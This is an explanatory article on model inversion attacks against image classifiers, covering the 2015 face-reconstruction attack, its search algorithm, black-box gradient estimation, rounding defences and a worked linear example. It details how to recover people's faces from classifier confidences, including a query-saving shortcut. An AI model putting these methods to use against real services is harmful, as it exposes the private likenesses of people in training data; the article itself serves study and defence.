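# Model inversion attacks on image classifiers, and why the recovered images look like blurry class averages

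## What a model inversion attack does

A model inversion attack tries to reveal what an image classifier's training images looked like by searching for an input that the classifier scores highly for a chosen class. An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as cat, dog and ship, or the names of forty people. The attacker has no training images, only the model (or a connection to it) and the name of a class. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the technique to images in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, recovering recognisable faces from face classifiers. The recovered image, called the reconstruction, is often blurry and often looks more like many photographs of the class overlaid than like any one photograph.

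### From pixels to confidences

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has an integer from 0 to 255 for each of three colours, so a photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high is a list of 1,440,000 integers. The simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It does this once for every class, with a separate set of weights each time.

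In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) work through an example with three classes and a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2.

| Class | Weights for the four pixels | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0.0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

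The cat score, for instance, is 0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8. (The lecture slide gives 61.95 for ship, which is the sum before adding the bias.) Dog has the highest score, so the classifier predicts dog.

These raw scores are the logits, in the terminology that UC Berkeley teaches in its own machine learning course. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, which makes it awkward to read on its own. The softmax function turns a set of logits z₁ to zₖ into probabilities:

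confidence of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 have exponentials of about 24.5, 164.0 and 0.2, so the confidences are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. Confidence here means only this number, which may not match how often the classifier is right.

Deep networks follow the same pattern with more steps. They pass the pixels through many layers of weighted sums, most followed by a simple non-linear function, and the last layer produces the logits. Fredrikson and colleagues split a classifier of any depth into a function that computes the confidences and another that picks the class with the highest confidence. The split matters for security because a company that sells access to a classifier can choose to return the confidences or only the winning label.

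### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are arbitrary numbers and the classifier's answers are useless. Training needs a collection of labelled images and a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. If the correct class was the one with confidence 0.13 above, the loss on that image is 2.04. At a confidence of 0.99, it would be 0.01. The training program looks for weights that make the average loss over the images small.

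It finds them by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry is a slope: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises and everything else stays put. The program then moves every weight a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass, working from the loss back through the layers. The program then repeats this with new batches of images, many thousands of times for a large network.

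During training, the images stay the same while the weights change in many small steps. The images influence the model only through these steps, and the finished model contains the weights but no images. Anything an attacker learns about the training images from the model alone must therefore come from the weights.

### The first attack, on a drug-dosing model

The term "model inversion" comes from a medical study. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is hard to dose because the right amount can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied a linear model that predicts a patient's stable dose from genes, demographic details and medical history. Their attacker knows a patient's background and actual stable dose, and wants to infer a genetic marker. One of the two relevant genes, VKORC1,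 comes in three combinations, so the attacker runs the model with each one and compares the predicted dose with the real one. A combination scores higher if its predicted dose is close to the real dose, allowing for the model's usual error, and if it is common among patients. Always guessing the most common combination would be right 36% of the time. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, about five points short of a model trained directly to predict the gene, but for the other gene, CYP2C9, it did no better than guessing. Whether this breached anyone's privacy is disputed, but the method worked for VKORC1 because there were only three combinations to try. An attacker can't try every possible image. The face images that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a year later had 10,304 pixels, each of which could take any value between 0 and 1. Even if every pixel could only be black or white,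 the number of possible images would have more than 3,100 digits.

### Holding the weights still and changing the pixels

The attacker can avoid listing candidates by starting from one image and improving it. Gradient descent improves weights this way, and the same method works for pixels. The attacker freezes the weights, picks a class, and uses backpropagation to compute how fast that class's score rises as each pixel gets brighter. These slopes, one per pixel, are the gradient with respect to the input. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the score, recomputes the slopes, and repeats.

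In the four-pixel example, raising the fourth pixel by 1 raises the cat logit by 2.0, the weight on that pixel. The gradient of the cat logit is therefore the four cat weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0). A step of size 10 along the gradient changes the pixels from 56, 231, 24 and 2 to 58, 226, 25 and 22, and raises the cat logit from −96.8 to −53.8. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, but a deep network's gradient changes with the image, so the program has to recompute it at each step.

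Researchers used this procedure to look inside networks before anyone used it to attack them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and then searched, for a class c, for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

Here S_c(I) is the logit of class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The procedure is the same as training, except that the weights are fixed and the image changes. The second term penalizes large pixel values. A linear logit has no maximum, so without this penalty a search could keep raising the score forever by making bright pixels brighter and dark ones darker.

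Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the mean of the training set to the result. Since they had subtracted that mean from the photographs before training, the search in effect began at the average training image. Many later searches begin from random noise instead. Each image Simonyan and colleagues produced combined several aspects of a class's appearance, and they took it to show the network's general notion of the class, not any particular image.

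Should the search climb the logit or the confidence? They tried both, and the confidence gave poor pictures. The reason is that a confidence can rise in two ways, because the class's own logit goes up or because the others go down. Written out, the gradient of the confidence p of class c is

p × (gradient of c's logit − average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their confidences)

In the four-pixel example almost all the confidence is on dog, so the bracket is approximately the cat weights minus the dog weights, or −1.3, −1.8, −2.0 and 2.0. A search in that direction darkens the first and third pixels, even though brightening them would raise the cat score, because darkening them lowers the dog score more than the cat score. Cat's confidence in this image is about 10⁻²³², so the factor p in front makes the slope effectively zero in every direction, and the search would barely move.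 Using the logarithm of the confidence removes that factor, but the search still moves away from other classes. Neither choice is wrong, but they produce different pictures, so an odd-looking reconstruction may come partly from this choice as well as from the classifier.

The word "inversion" is slightly misleading because a classifier has no inverse function. A classifier that sorts 32 by 32 colour images into ten classes takes in 3,072 numbers and puts out ten, so a huge number of different inputs share the same output. (In the example, the fourth pixel can take any value without changing the dog logit.) The search returns one of the many images that score well, and which one depends on where it starts, how long it runs, and what the attacker optimizes for besides a high score. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the general objective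 as a sum of two terms, one for how far the classifier's output is from the target and one for how unlike a natural image the candidate is. The second term is an image prior, and the penalty on squared pixel values is a very weak one.

### What the attacker can reach

Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights, usually because the owner has published them. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. That was enough for the warfarin attack, which only ran the model forwards. It can also be enough for an attack on images if the service returns confidences. The attacker estimates the gradient by changing each pixel slightly in turn and measuring how the confidence changes. This takes about two queries per pixel, or about 20,000 queries for a single step on the 10,304-pixel faces.

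If the service returns only the predicted label, a small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so this method fails. Zhou and colleagues report that attacks on such services are still feasible, but they call this the least information an attacker can have. Weaker access generally requires more queries or data.

### Four things an attacker might recover

People use the name "model inversion" for attacks with different aims. The warfarin attacker already has most of a known patient's record and wants to infer the one missing entry. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues ran a similar attack on decision trees, which are models that sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. Customers of an online service had trained these trees on survey answers. Given the published tree and a respondent's other answers, the attack inferred whether that person had admitted to cheating on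 a partner. It never wrongly identified anyone as having said yes, but it found only about a fifth of those who had.

An attacker who has only a label can try to produce a typical picture of that class, which need not match any photograph in the training set. Recovering a specific training image is much harder, because the result must resemble the original closely enough for someone to match the two.

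In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker already has an image and wants to know whether it was used in training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a simple version in its guide to attacks on machine learning. Training lowers the model's loss on the training images, so the attacker computes the loss on the image and labels it a member if that loss is below the training set's average. This yes-or-no answer can still do harm, for example by revealing a diagnosis when the training data came from patients with a rare disease.

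Most model inversion attacks on image classifiers try to recover a picture typical of a class, and NIST uses the term only for attacks with that aim. Zhou and colleagues define it more broadly, to include recovering hidden attributes and specific training images. NIST also says that model inversion yields images similar in meaning to the training images but cannot directly reconstruct them. That limit is mostly reassuring for a class such as "ship", but in a face classifier each class is one person, so a picture typical of the class is a portrait of that person, whether or not it matches a training photograph.

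NIST's remark is also about one method. The same guide lists attacks that have recovered actual training examples from a classifier's weights, so the weights can hold more than model inversion usually recovers. This makes the blurry results hard to interpret. A reconstruction may look like the class average (the pixel-by-pixel mean of the class's training images) because training preserved only something like that mean. It may also look that way because a search for a high score tends to find a blurry, average-looking picture, whatever else the weights contain.

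## The 2015 attack on three face classifiers

In 2015 several companies sold face recognition over the internet, and their services commonly returned a confidence score with each name. Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to know whether a customer who knew only a person's name could recover a picture of that person's face. They trained their own three classifiers on public photographs and attacked those.

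The photographs came from AT&T's laboratory in Cambridge, England, which had collected ten greyscale images of each of 40 people, with varied lighting and expressions, and with or without glasses. Each image is 92 pixels wide and 112 high, which gives the 10,304 pixels mentioned earlier. Fredrikson and colleagues trained on seven images of each person and tested on the other three, for a total of 280 training images and 120 test images.

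### Three classifiers for the same forty people

The simplest classifier was softmax regression, the linear classifier from the cat, dog and ship example with a softmax on the end. It had one weight per pixel for each person, 412,160 in total, plus 40 biases. Its error rate was 7.5%.

The one-hidden-layer network has 3,000 units between the pixels and the names. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the pixels and applies the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The softmax layer takes those 3,000 values as input. The network has about 31 million weights and had an error rate of 4.2%.

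The stacked denoising autoencoder is the deepest of the three classifiers. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a shorter list of numbers (a code) and rebuild the input from that code. A denoising autoencoder trains on deliberately damaged inputs and learns to rebuild the originals. Fredrikson and colleagues stacked two of these, with 1,000 and 300 sigmoid units, and put a softmax layer on top. The classifier's error rate was 3.3%.

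On 120 photographs, those percentages come to nine, five and four mistakes. The best and worst classifiers differed by only five mistakes, so the accuracy ranking is weak evidence about anything else.

### The search, line by line

Fredrikson and colleagues called their algorithm MI-Face. The attacker supplies a target name, and the algorithm then searches as follows, with the settings they used for faces.

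1. Define the cost of an image as 1 − (confidence in the target person) + (an optional extra term).
2. Start from an image whose pixels are all 0.
3. Compute the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels, subtract 0.1 times that gradient from the image, and pass the result through an optional image-processing function.
4. Stop if the new cost is at least as high as the highest of the previous 100 costs.
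5. Stop if the new cost is at or below a threshold, which is 0.99 in the paper.
6. Otherwise return to step 3, up to 5,000 times. At the end, return the image with the lowest cost and the cost itself.

Lowering the cost is the same as raising the confidence, so the search can succeed partly by making the image less like the other 39 people. The extra term was zero in the main attack. Fredrikson and colleagues included it for a second attack, in which the attacker uses a photograph with the face blurred out to guide the search toward a sharper picture of the same person.

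Starting from an all-zero image avoids the flat slopes that stalled the search for a cat in the four-pixel example. A linear classifier's logits for this image are just its biases, so unless the biases are large, each of the 40 people starts with a confidence of about 1/40, and the slopes are large enough to follow.

It also means the 2015 attack had no random start. In *MIRROR*, a 2022 paper on a later attack, An, Tao and colleagues summarise the method as altering a random input, but nothing in the published algorithm is random, so two runs on the same classifier should give the same picture. Fredrikson and colleagues reported no runs from other starting images, so we can't tell from their results whether different starts would have led to different faces.

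The stopping rule in step 4 lets the search continue when the cost rises, as long as the cost stays below its highest value from the last 100 steps.

The threshold in step 5 can't be right as printed. The cost is one minus the confidence, and the all-zero image already has a confidence of about 0.025, so its cost of 0.975 is below the threshold of 0.99. The search would stop after one step, yet the attack on the softmax classifier took 5.6 steps on average. The paper's running text reverses the comparison and stops the search when the cost is at least 0.99, which would end it only when it was failing. The threshold makes sense if 0.99 is a confidence, so that the search stops when the cost falls to 0.01.

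A widely available implementation, *Model Inversion MIFace* in the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, doesn't settle the question. It has the same all-zero start, step size and window of 100, but allows 10,000 steps. It also has a default threshold of 0.99. Its developers document this only as a "threshold for descent stopping criterion", and don't specify whether it applies to the cost or the confidence, or in which direction. Anyone who reruns the attack should check this first, because a search that stops too early still returns an image.

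### What the denoising and sharpening did

The image-processing function in step 3 left the image unchanged for the softmax classifier and the one-hidden-layer network, but the attack on the autoencoder network needed extra processing. An attacker with white-box access can separate that network's layers, so Fredrikson and colleagues searched over the 1,000 numbers of the first autoencoder's code instead of the 10,304 pixels. At each step of the search, their program decoded the current code into an image, applied a denoising filter and then a sharpening filter, and encoded the result again.

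The denoising filter used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings. This smooths out speckle and mostly preserves edges. The sharpening filter then increased the contrast at the edges. According to Fredrikson and colleagues, the processing removed a substantial amount of noise, brought out recognisable features, and moved the relative brightness of the pixels closer to that of the training images. They showed one face with and without the processing, and gave no recognition scores for unprocessed reconstructions.

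The two filters act as an image prior. They contain no information about any of the 40 people, so they can't add a particular person's nose, but they push the image towards the smooth areas and clear edges found in real photographs. Some of what looks like a face in the autoencoder's reconstructions therefore comes from the filters.

### The least accurate classifier gave the sharpest face

| Classifier | Hidden units | Error | Average steps | Average time | Reconstruction |
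|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | none | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds | Sharp, recognisable features |
| One-hidden-layer network | 3,000 | 4.2% | 3,096 | 21.6 minutes | Faint outline of the features |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | 1,000 and 300 | 3.3% | 4,729 | 11.5 minutes | Considerably blurrier, even with the filters |

The times are for a computer with eight processor cores. The autoencoder attack took more steps than the attack on the one-hidden-layer network but finished sooner, because each step involved a shorter list of numbers.

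The recovered faces got worse as the classifiers got more accurate, and the autoencoder, the most accurate of the three, gave the blurriest face. A better classifier therefore does not simply store a better picture of each person. The softmax classifier gives a clean face because it has no hidden layers, so each step of the attack adds only a mixture of the classifier's own weights to the picture.

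The blur in the images from the other two classifiers is harder to explain, and some of it may come from the search. The autoencoder runs averaged 4,729 steps out of a maximum of 5,000, so most must have reached or nearly reached the limit. Fredrikson and colleagues chose their settings partly to keep the computing time manageable. Many of the blurry faces may therefore be unfinished. Sigmoid units make this worse, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4 and is close to zero for inputs far from zero. Each sigmoid layer tends to shrink the gradient, and the step size stayed at 0.1 throughout.

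Zhang (2021), in *MIA*, an unofficial re-implementation for the softmax classifier and the one-hidden-layer network, replaced the cost function with the negative logarithm of the confidence because it gave better results. The logarithm keeps the slopes from vanishing when the confidence is low. Zhang left out the denoising and described the results as slightly noisy, but did not test whether people could recognise them.

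The ordering could mean that the deeper networks contain less information about each face, or that they contain just as much in a form this search recovers badly. We can't tell which from this experiment, because it covered only three classifiers, one set of photographs and one search method.

Later researchers did not regard the results on the deeper classifiers as a success. *The Secret Revealer*, a 2020 paper that introduced a different attack, reported that inversion had succeeded only on simple models such as linear and logistic regression, and that attempts on even simple neural networks had not produced convincing results. The pictures that made the 2015 attack well known came from its easiest target, the classifier without hidden layers, as did both faces that An and colleagues reprinted from the 2015 paper to represent the method.

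### How often people recognised the faces

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the reconstructions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker looked at a reconstruction and five photographs of faces, and either picked the photograph they thought showed the same person or answered that the person was not present. With six possible answers, a random guess is right about 17% of the time.

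The target person was among the five photographs in 80% of the tasks. In another 10%, workers got an ordinary photograph instead of a reconstruction, to check how well they matched faces. Fredrikson and colleagues took the photographs of the target from the three they had held back from training, so workers had to recognise the person and not just match a training image. The researchers ran every batch three times with the same images. Workers got 8 cents per task plus 5 cents for a correct answer, and most answered in under 40 seconds.

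For the softmax classifier, workers were right 75% of the time overall, counting correct answers that the person was not present. When the target was among the five photographs, they picked the right one up to 87% of the time. Skilled workers, who had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right, reached almost 95%.

For the other two classifiers, Fredrikson and colleagues published a bar chart without exact numbers, in which both scored below the softmax classifier. They also reported that every classifier's reconstructions beat guessing by at least a factor of two, so workers must have been right at least a third of the time even with the blurriest faces, though they may still have been wrong more often than right.

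The figure for skilled workers is inflated because Fredrikson and colleagues selected them by their scores on the same test, excluding everyone who scored below 75%. The 75% and 87% figures are better guides. The line-up was also fairly easy, because the four other faces were chosen at random from the training set, not for their resemblance to the target.

The test measured whether a reconstruction was recognisable, not how close it was to any one training photograph or to the average of the seven. Since each class here is one person, an average of that person's seven photographs would probably pass the test as well. The attack may therefore have reached its 87% identification rate without recovering anything more specific than an average.

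### Attacking without the weights

All the results so far used the weights. Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked the softmax classifier with black-box access, estimating each gradient from about 20,600 queries, and the reconstructions looked identical to those made with the weights. Each took about a minute.

For the two deeper networks, the researchers only estimated how long the attack would take, at 50 to 80 days for a single face. At 70 milliseconds per query, one estimated gradient takes 24 minutes, so the 3,096 steps for the one-hidden-layer network take 52 days and the 4,729 steps for the autoencoder take 79 days. The same calculation gives more than two hours for the softmax classifier, so the reported time of one minute must come from much faster queries, probably to a classifier on the same computer.

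An attacker can reconstruct faces from a softmax classifier with fewer queries than estimating gradients would take. The logarithm of the ratio between two people's confidences equals the difference between their logits. The attacker can query the all-zero image, then 10,304 images that each have a single white pixel. Comparing the confidences for each of these with those for the all-zero image gives the difference between any two people's weights for that pixel. These differences are enough for the attack, since adding the same number to everyone's logit leaves the confidences unchanged. This takes 10,305 queries, about half as many as estimating one gradient, and the attacker can then reconstruct all 40 faces without another query. The method works only if the service returns precise confidences for all 40 people.

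Attacking a deeper network doesn't necessarily take months. In *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023) repeated the worker test with the faces of the same 40 people. They attacked a convolutional network, a deep network that applies the same small filters across the whole image, using only the confidence of the winning class. Their 22 participants were right 73% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the target person was among the five photographs, close to the 2015 results for the softmax classifier.

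Dionysiou and colleagues trained a generator on public photographs of celebrities, then searched over the 20 numbers that control its output, so every candidate already looked like a face. Because they searched over these numbers instead of pixels, their fastest search took only 230 queries and 21 seconds per face, and participants matched 71% of its faces correctly. Much of the realism comes from the generator, which makes it harder to judge how much came from the classifier. Still, the estimate of 50 to 80 days was evidently due to changing one pixel at a time, not to any protection from the classifier's depth.

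### Rounding the confidences

One possible defence is to round the confidences the attacker sees. A small change to one pixel barely changes the confidence, so rounding can hide it. Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the softmax classifier's confidences to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and ran the black-box attack each time. At 0.05 the face was no longer recognisable, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image.

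The result was probably empty because the search never moved from its all-zero start. Each person's confidence there is about 0.025, which rounds to 0. Changing one pixel slightly leaves the rounded value at 0, so every estimated slope is zero.

Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that a face recognition service could return confidences that resist reconstruction but are still useful for many purposes. This applies only to black-box access, because an attacker who has the weights can compute exact confidences. The researchers saw no obvious way to degrade the gradient for such an attacker without making the classifier less useful.

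Rounding also does not stop every attack on a face classifier. *FaceLeaks* (2020) rounded the outputs of three face recognition systems to one significant figure and then tried to infer which data had been in the training set, an attack called membership inference. The attack still scored 0.70, 0.68 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which shows that rounded confidences can still carry information about the training data. This is not evidence that the 2015 attack would survive rounding, because membership inference doesn't depend on tiny changes to single pixels.

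Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding only against their existing attack and cautioned that they had not yet evaluated whether attackers could adapt. An attacker could, for example, change large patches of the image at once, so that the confidence changes enough to be visible after rounding.

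## A two-class linear classifier worked by hand

Softmax regression gave the clearest faces of the three classifiers in the 2015 attack, and it is the only one simple enough to invert by hand. An example with two classes and four pixels is small enough to work through in full. It shows whether different starting images lead to the same reconstruction, and why that reconstruction sometimes matches the class average and sometimes looks nothing like it.

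### Training on four images

This example uses greyscale images of 2 by 2 pixels, with pixels 1 and 2 in the top row and pixels 3 and 4 in the bottom row. Pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, with mid-grey at 0. Class A images have a bright top row and a dark bottom row, and class B images have the reverse.

| Training image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
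| A, first | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| A, second | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| B, first | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B, second | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The average of class A is (0.3, 0.4, −0.3, −0.4), and the average of class B is its negative.

Two classes need only one logit, w·x + b. Here x is the image, w the weights, b the bias, and w·x the sum of each pixel times its weight. The logistic function σ turns the logit into the confidence in class A:

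p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The confidence in class B is 1 − p. (A softmax classifier with two sets of weights gives the same confidences if w is A's weights minus B's.) Since w has one weight per pixel, it can be laid out as a 2 by 2 picture, called the weight image.

The loss on a class A image is −log p, and its slope with respect to the weights is −(1 − p)x. On a class B image, the loss is −log(1 − p) and the slope is px. A training step moves against the slope, so it adds a multiple of every class A image to the weights and subtracts a multiple of every class B image. The multiplier for each image is the probability the classifier assigned to the wrong class.

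Start with all weights and the bias at zero. Every confidence is then 0.5, so one step of size 1 on the summed loss adds half of each A image and subtracts half of each B image:

w = (0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8)

The bias stays at 0, because the two classes push it equally in opposite directions. These weights are exactly the average of class A minus the average of class B. For n images in each class and a step size η, the same calculation gives

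w = (ηn / 2) × (average of A − average of B)

Later steps change the multipliers but still only add and subtract training images, so after any number of steps the weights are a weighted sum of those images, with positive multipliers for class A and negative ones for class B. The individual images can't be recovered from the weights alone. For example, if both class A images had been (0.3, 0.4, −0.3, −0.4) and both class B images had been the negative of that, one step would have produced the same w.

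### Every search step runs along the weight image

The attacker now holds w and b still and changes x. When the logit rises by a small amount, log p rises by 1 − p times that amount, and the slope of the logit with respect to the pixels is w. So

gradient of log p = (1 − p)w

The gradient of the logit is w, and the gradient of p is p(1 − p)w. Both point in the same direction, so choosing between them affects only the length of each step. In the three-class example with cat, dog and ship, the gradients of the logit and the confidence pointed in different directions. To make the image look like class B, the attacker follows the gradient of log(1 − p), which is −pw, so each step subtracts a multiple of the weight image instead of adding one.

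Any image is the sum of a multiple of w and a remainder at right angles to w, meaning that the remainder's pixels, multiplied by the weights and added up, come to zero. The remainder has no effect on the logit, so the search leaves it as it was in the starting image.

This remainder makes up nearly all of a real image. If the search starts from random noise with 10,304 independent pixels, on average only 1/10,304 of the noise's squared length lies along w. Without a penalty, reconstructions from two random starts look alike only if the noise is small compared with the multiple of w that the search adds. Fredrikson and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from an all-zero image, which has no remainder.

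### Two starts, with and without a penalty

The first starting image is (0.4, −0.3, 0.4, −0.3), which is perpendicular to w, so the classifier's confidence in class A is 0.5. The second is (−0.2, −0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which has a dark top and a bright bottom like class B. It equals −0.5w plus 0.1 on every pixel, and the confidence in class A is 0.27.

After ten steps of size 1 up the gradient of log p, the classifier assigns both images a confidence of about 0.95, but their pixels still differ by 0.28 to 0.43. Most of this difference comes from their remainders. Both images also have pixel values far outside the range from black to white.

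Now add a penalty on squared pixel values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, so that the search maximises

log p(x) − (λ/2)‖x‖²

The factor of a half is there only to simplify the gradient, which becomes (1 − p)w − λx. The new term, −λx, shrinks the whole image at every step, including the remainder. With λ = 0.5 and a step size of 1, the remainder halves each time.

| | First start | Second start |
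|---|---|---|
| Starting image | (0.40, −0.30, 0.40, −0.30) | (−0.20, −0.30, 0.40, 0.50) |
| 10 steps, no penalty | (1.31, 0.91, −0.51, −1.51) | (0.99, 1.29, −0.79, −1.09) |
| 1 step, with penalty | (0.50, 0.25, −0.10, −0.55) | (0.34, 0.43, −0.24, −0.33) |
| 3 steps, with penalty | (0.36, 0.38, −0.26, −0.45) | (0.32, 0.43, −0.30, −0.40) |
| 10 steps, with penalty | (0.31, 0.42, −0.31, −0.42) | (0.31, 0.42, −0.31, −0.42) |

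With the penalty, the two searches agree to two decimal places after ten steps, when only 1/1,024 of each remainder is left. The remainders can fade much more slowly, because each step multiplies them by 1 − (step size × λ). With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, they take about 690 steps to halve. A search that stopped after 100 steps would still show 90% of its random start, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the classifier held many different pictures of the class.

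### Why the penalised search has one solution

The two runs agree because only one image has the highest score, and any search with small enough steps reaches it. The slope of log p with respect to the logit is 1 − p, which falls as the logit rises. Along any straight line from one image to another, the logit changes at a constant rate, so log p either bends downwards or, if the logit doesn't change, stays flat. The penalty term −(λ/2)‖x‖² bends downwards along every line, so the score does too. If two different images shared the highest score, the image halfway between them would score higher than either, which is a contradiction.

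At the best image the gradient is zero, so (1 − p)w = λx. Writing p* for the confidence there,

x* = ((1 − p*) / λ) w

The solution is a positive multiple of the weight image, x = cw. Substituting this gives c = (1 − σ(c‖w‖² + b)) / λ. The left side rises with c and the right side falls, so the equation has one solution. In the example, ‖w‖² is 2 and b is 0. For λ = 0.5, c ≈ 0.52 and the reconstruction is (0.31, 0.42, −0.31, −0.42), compared with a class average of (0.3, 0.4, −0.3, −0.4).

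The match in size comes from the choice of λ.

| λ | Multiple of w | Reconstruction | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | (0.12, 0.16, −0.12, −0.16) | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | (0.31, 0.42, −0.31, −0.42) | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | (0.64, 0.85, −0.64, −0.85) | 0.89 |

At λ = 2 the picture is a faint grey version of the class average, and at λ = 0.1 its pixel values fall outside the range from black to white. An attacker who doesn't know the class average can't choose the λ that reproduces its contrast. The picture's direction, meaning the relative brightness of its pixels, is the same in every row, so the direction matches the class average equally well at every λ. A nonzero bias would also change the picture's magnitude but not its direction.

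Targeting class B instead gives x* = −(p*/λ)w, a negative multiple of the weight image. In the example, x* is (−0.31, −0.42, 0.31, 0.42). Apart from contrast, the two classes' reconstructions are photographic negatives of each other, so this attack can extract only one picture and its negative from a two-class linear classifier.

The penalty pulls the recovered image towards all-zero pixels, which are mid-grey here. On the more usual scale from 0 to 1, it would pull towards black, and every pixel with a negative weight would need a value below 0, which is outside the scale.

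### Pushing the pixels to their limits

Many attacks skip the penalty and instead clip each pixel to the valid range after every step. Since the search always moves along w, pixels with positive weights rise until they are white, and those with negative weights drop until they are black. In the example, the result is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), a white top row and a black bottom row, with a confidence of 0.80. Clipping has given the pixels with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 the same value. No valid image scores higher, but this one matches neither the class average nor any training image.

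Every search ends at this picture, except that pixels with zero weight keep their starting values. If training began from zero weights, the learned weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so a pixel that is 0 in every training image has zero weight. On a 0 to 1 scale, the black border around handwritten digits consists of such pixels. For a classifier trained this way on those digits, a search from random noise would return a black-and-white shape surrounded by unchanged noise.

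Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used the same fact to fool classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). An adversarial example is an image with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging change for a linear classifier shifts each pixel by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

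They printed the weights and the signs of the weights as pictures, and wrote that the sign picture was not readily recognisable as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin (2016) disagreed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showing that the weight image looks like the average 3 minus the average 7. Both observations can be true, because taking signs makes the weakest weight count as much as the strongest. A reconstruction pushed to the pixel limits may look like meaningless blotches even if the weights form a fairly clear picture.

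### What longer training does to the weight image

After the single training step in the example, the classifier's confidence is 0.723 on the first class A image and 0.739 on the second, so a second step would weight them by 0.277 and 0.261. The first image, which is harder to classify, counts slightly more, and the gap between the weights widens as training continues.

The weights' long-run behaviour depends on whether the classes are linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights and a bias puts every training image on the correct side. If the classes overlap in the right way, the loss has a single lowest point and training settles there, as *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) sets out. If they are separable, there is no lowest point, because doubling the weights and bias of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss. The classes in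 face classification are usually separable. Any 280 photographs with 10,304 pixels each are separable, however they are labelled, unless some photograph is an exact mixture of the others.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go when they grow without limit. Their size increases like the logarithm of the number of steps, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. The margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training image, and the maximum-margin classifier makes it as large as possible. The reason lies in the multipliers. As the weights grow, the multiplier of each image shrinks exponentially with its logit, so the images nearest the boundary, the support vectors, end up with almost all of the remaining influence. In the limit the weight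 image is a weighted sum of the support vectors alone. (A version of this condition holds for some deep networks, and Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used it to recover individual training images.)

All four images in the four-pixel example are support vectors, but the first image of each class has three times the weight of the second, which gives the maximum-margin direction (1, 1, −1, −1). With unlimited training, the classifier's reconstruction would have two equally bright pixels on top, whereas the class average has one at 0.3 and the other at 0.4.

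Training approaches the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. After one step, the weight image is 8.1 degrees from it. Continuing with steps of size 1 reduces the angle to about 6 degrees after a thousand steps and about 5 degrees after a million. Soudry and colleagues proved that for almost all data the remaining error in direction shrinks only as fast as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps. The training loss falls much faster, roughly halving each time the number of steps doubles. Their demonstration used data much like this example, with two points and their negatives, plus twelve points further from the boundary that did not affect the final direction.

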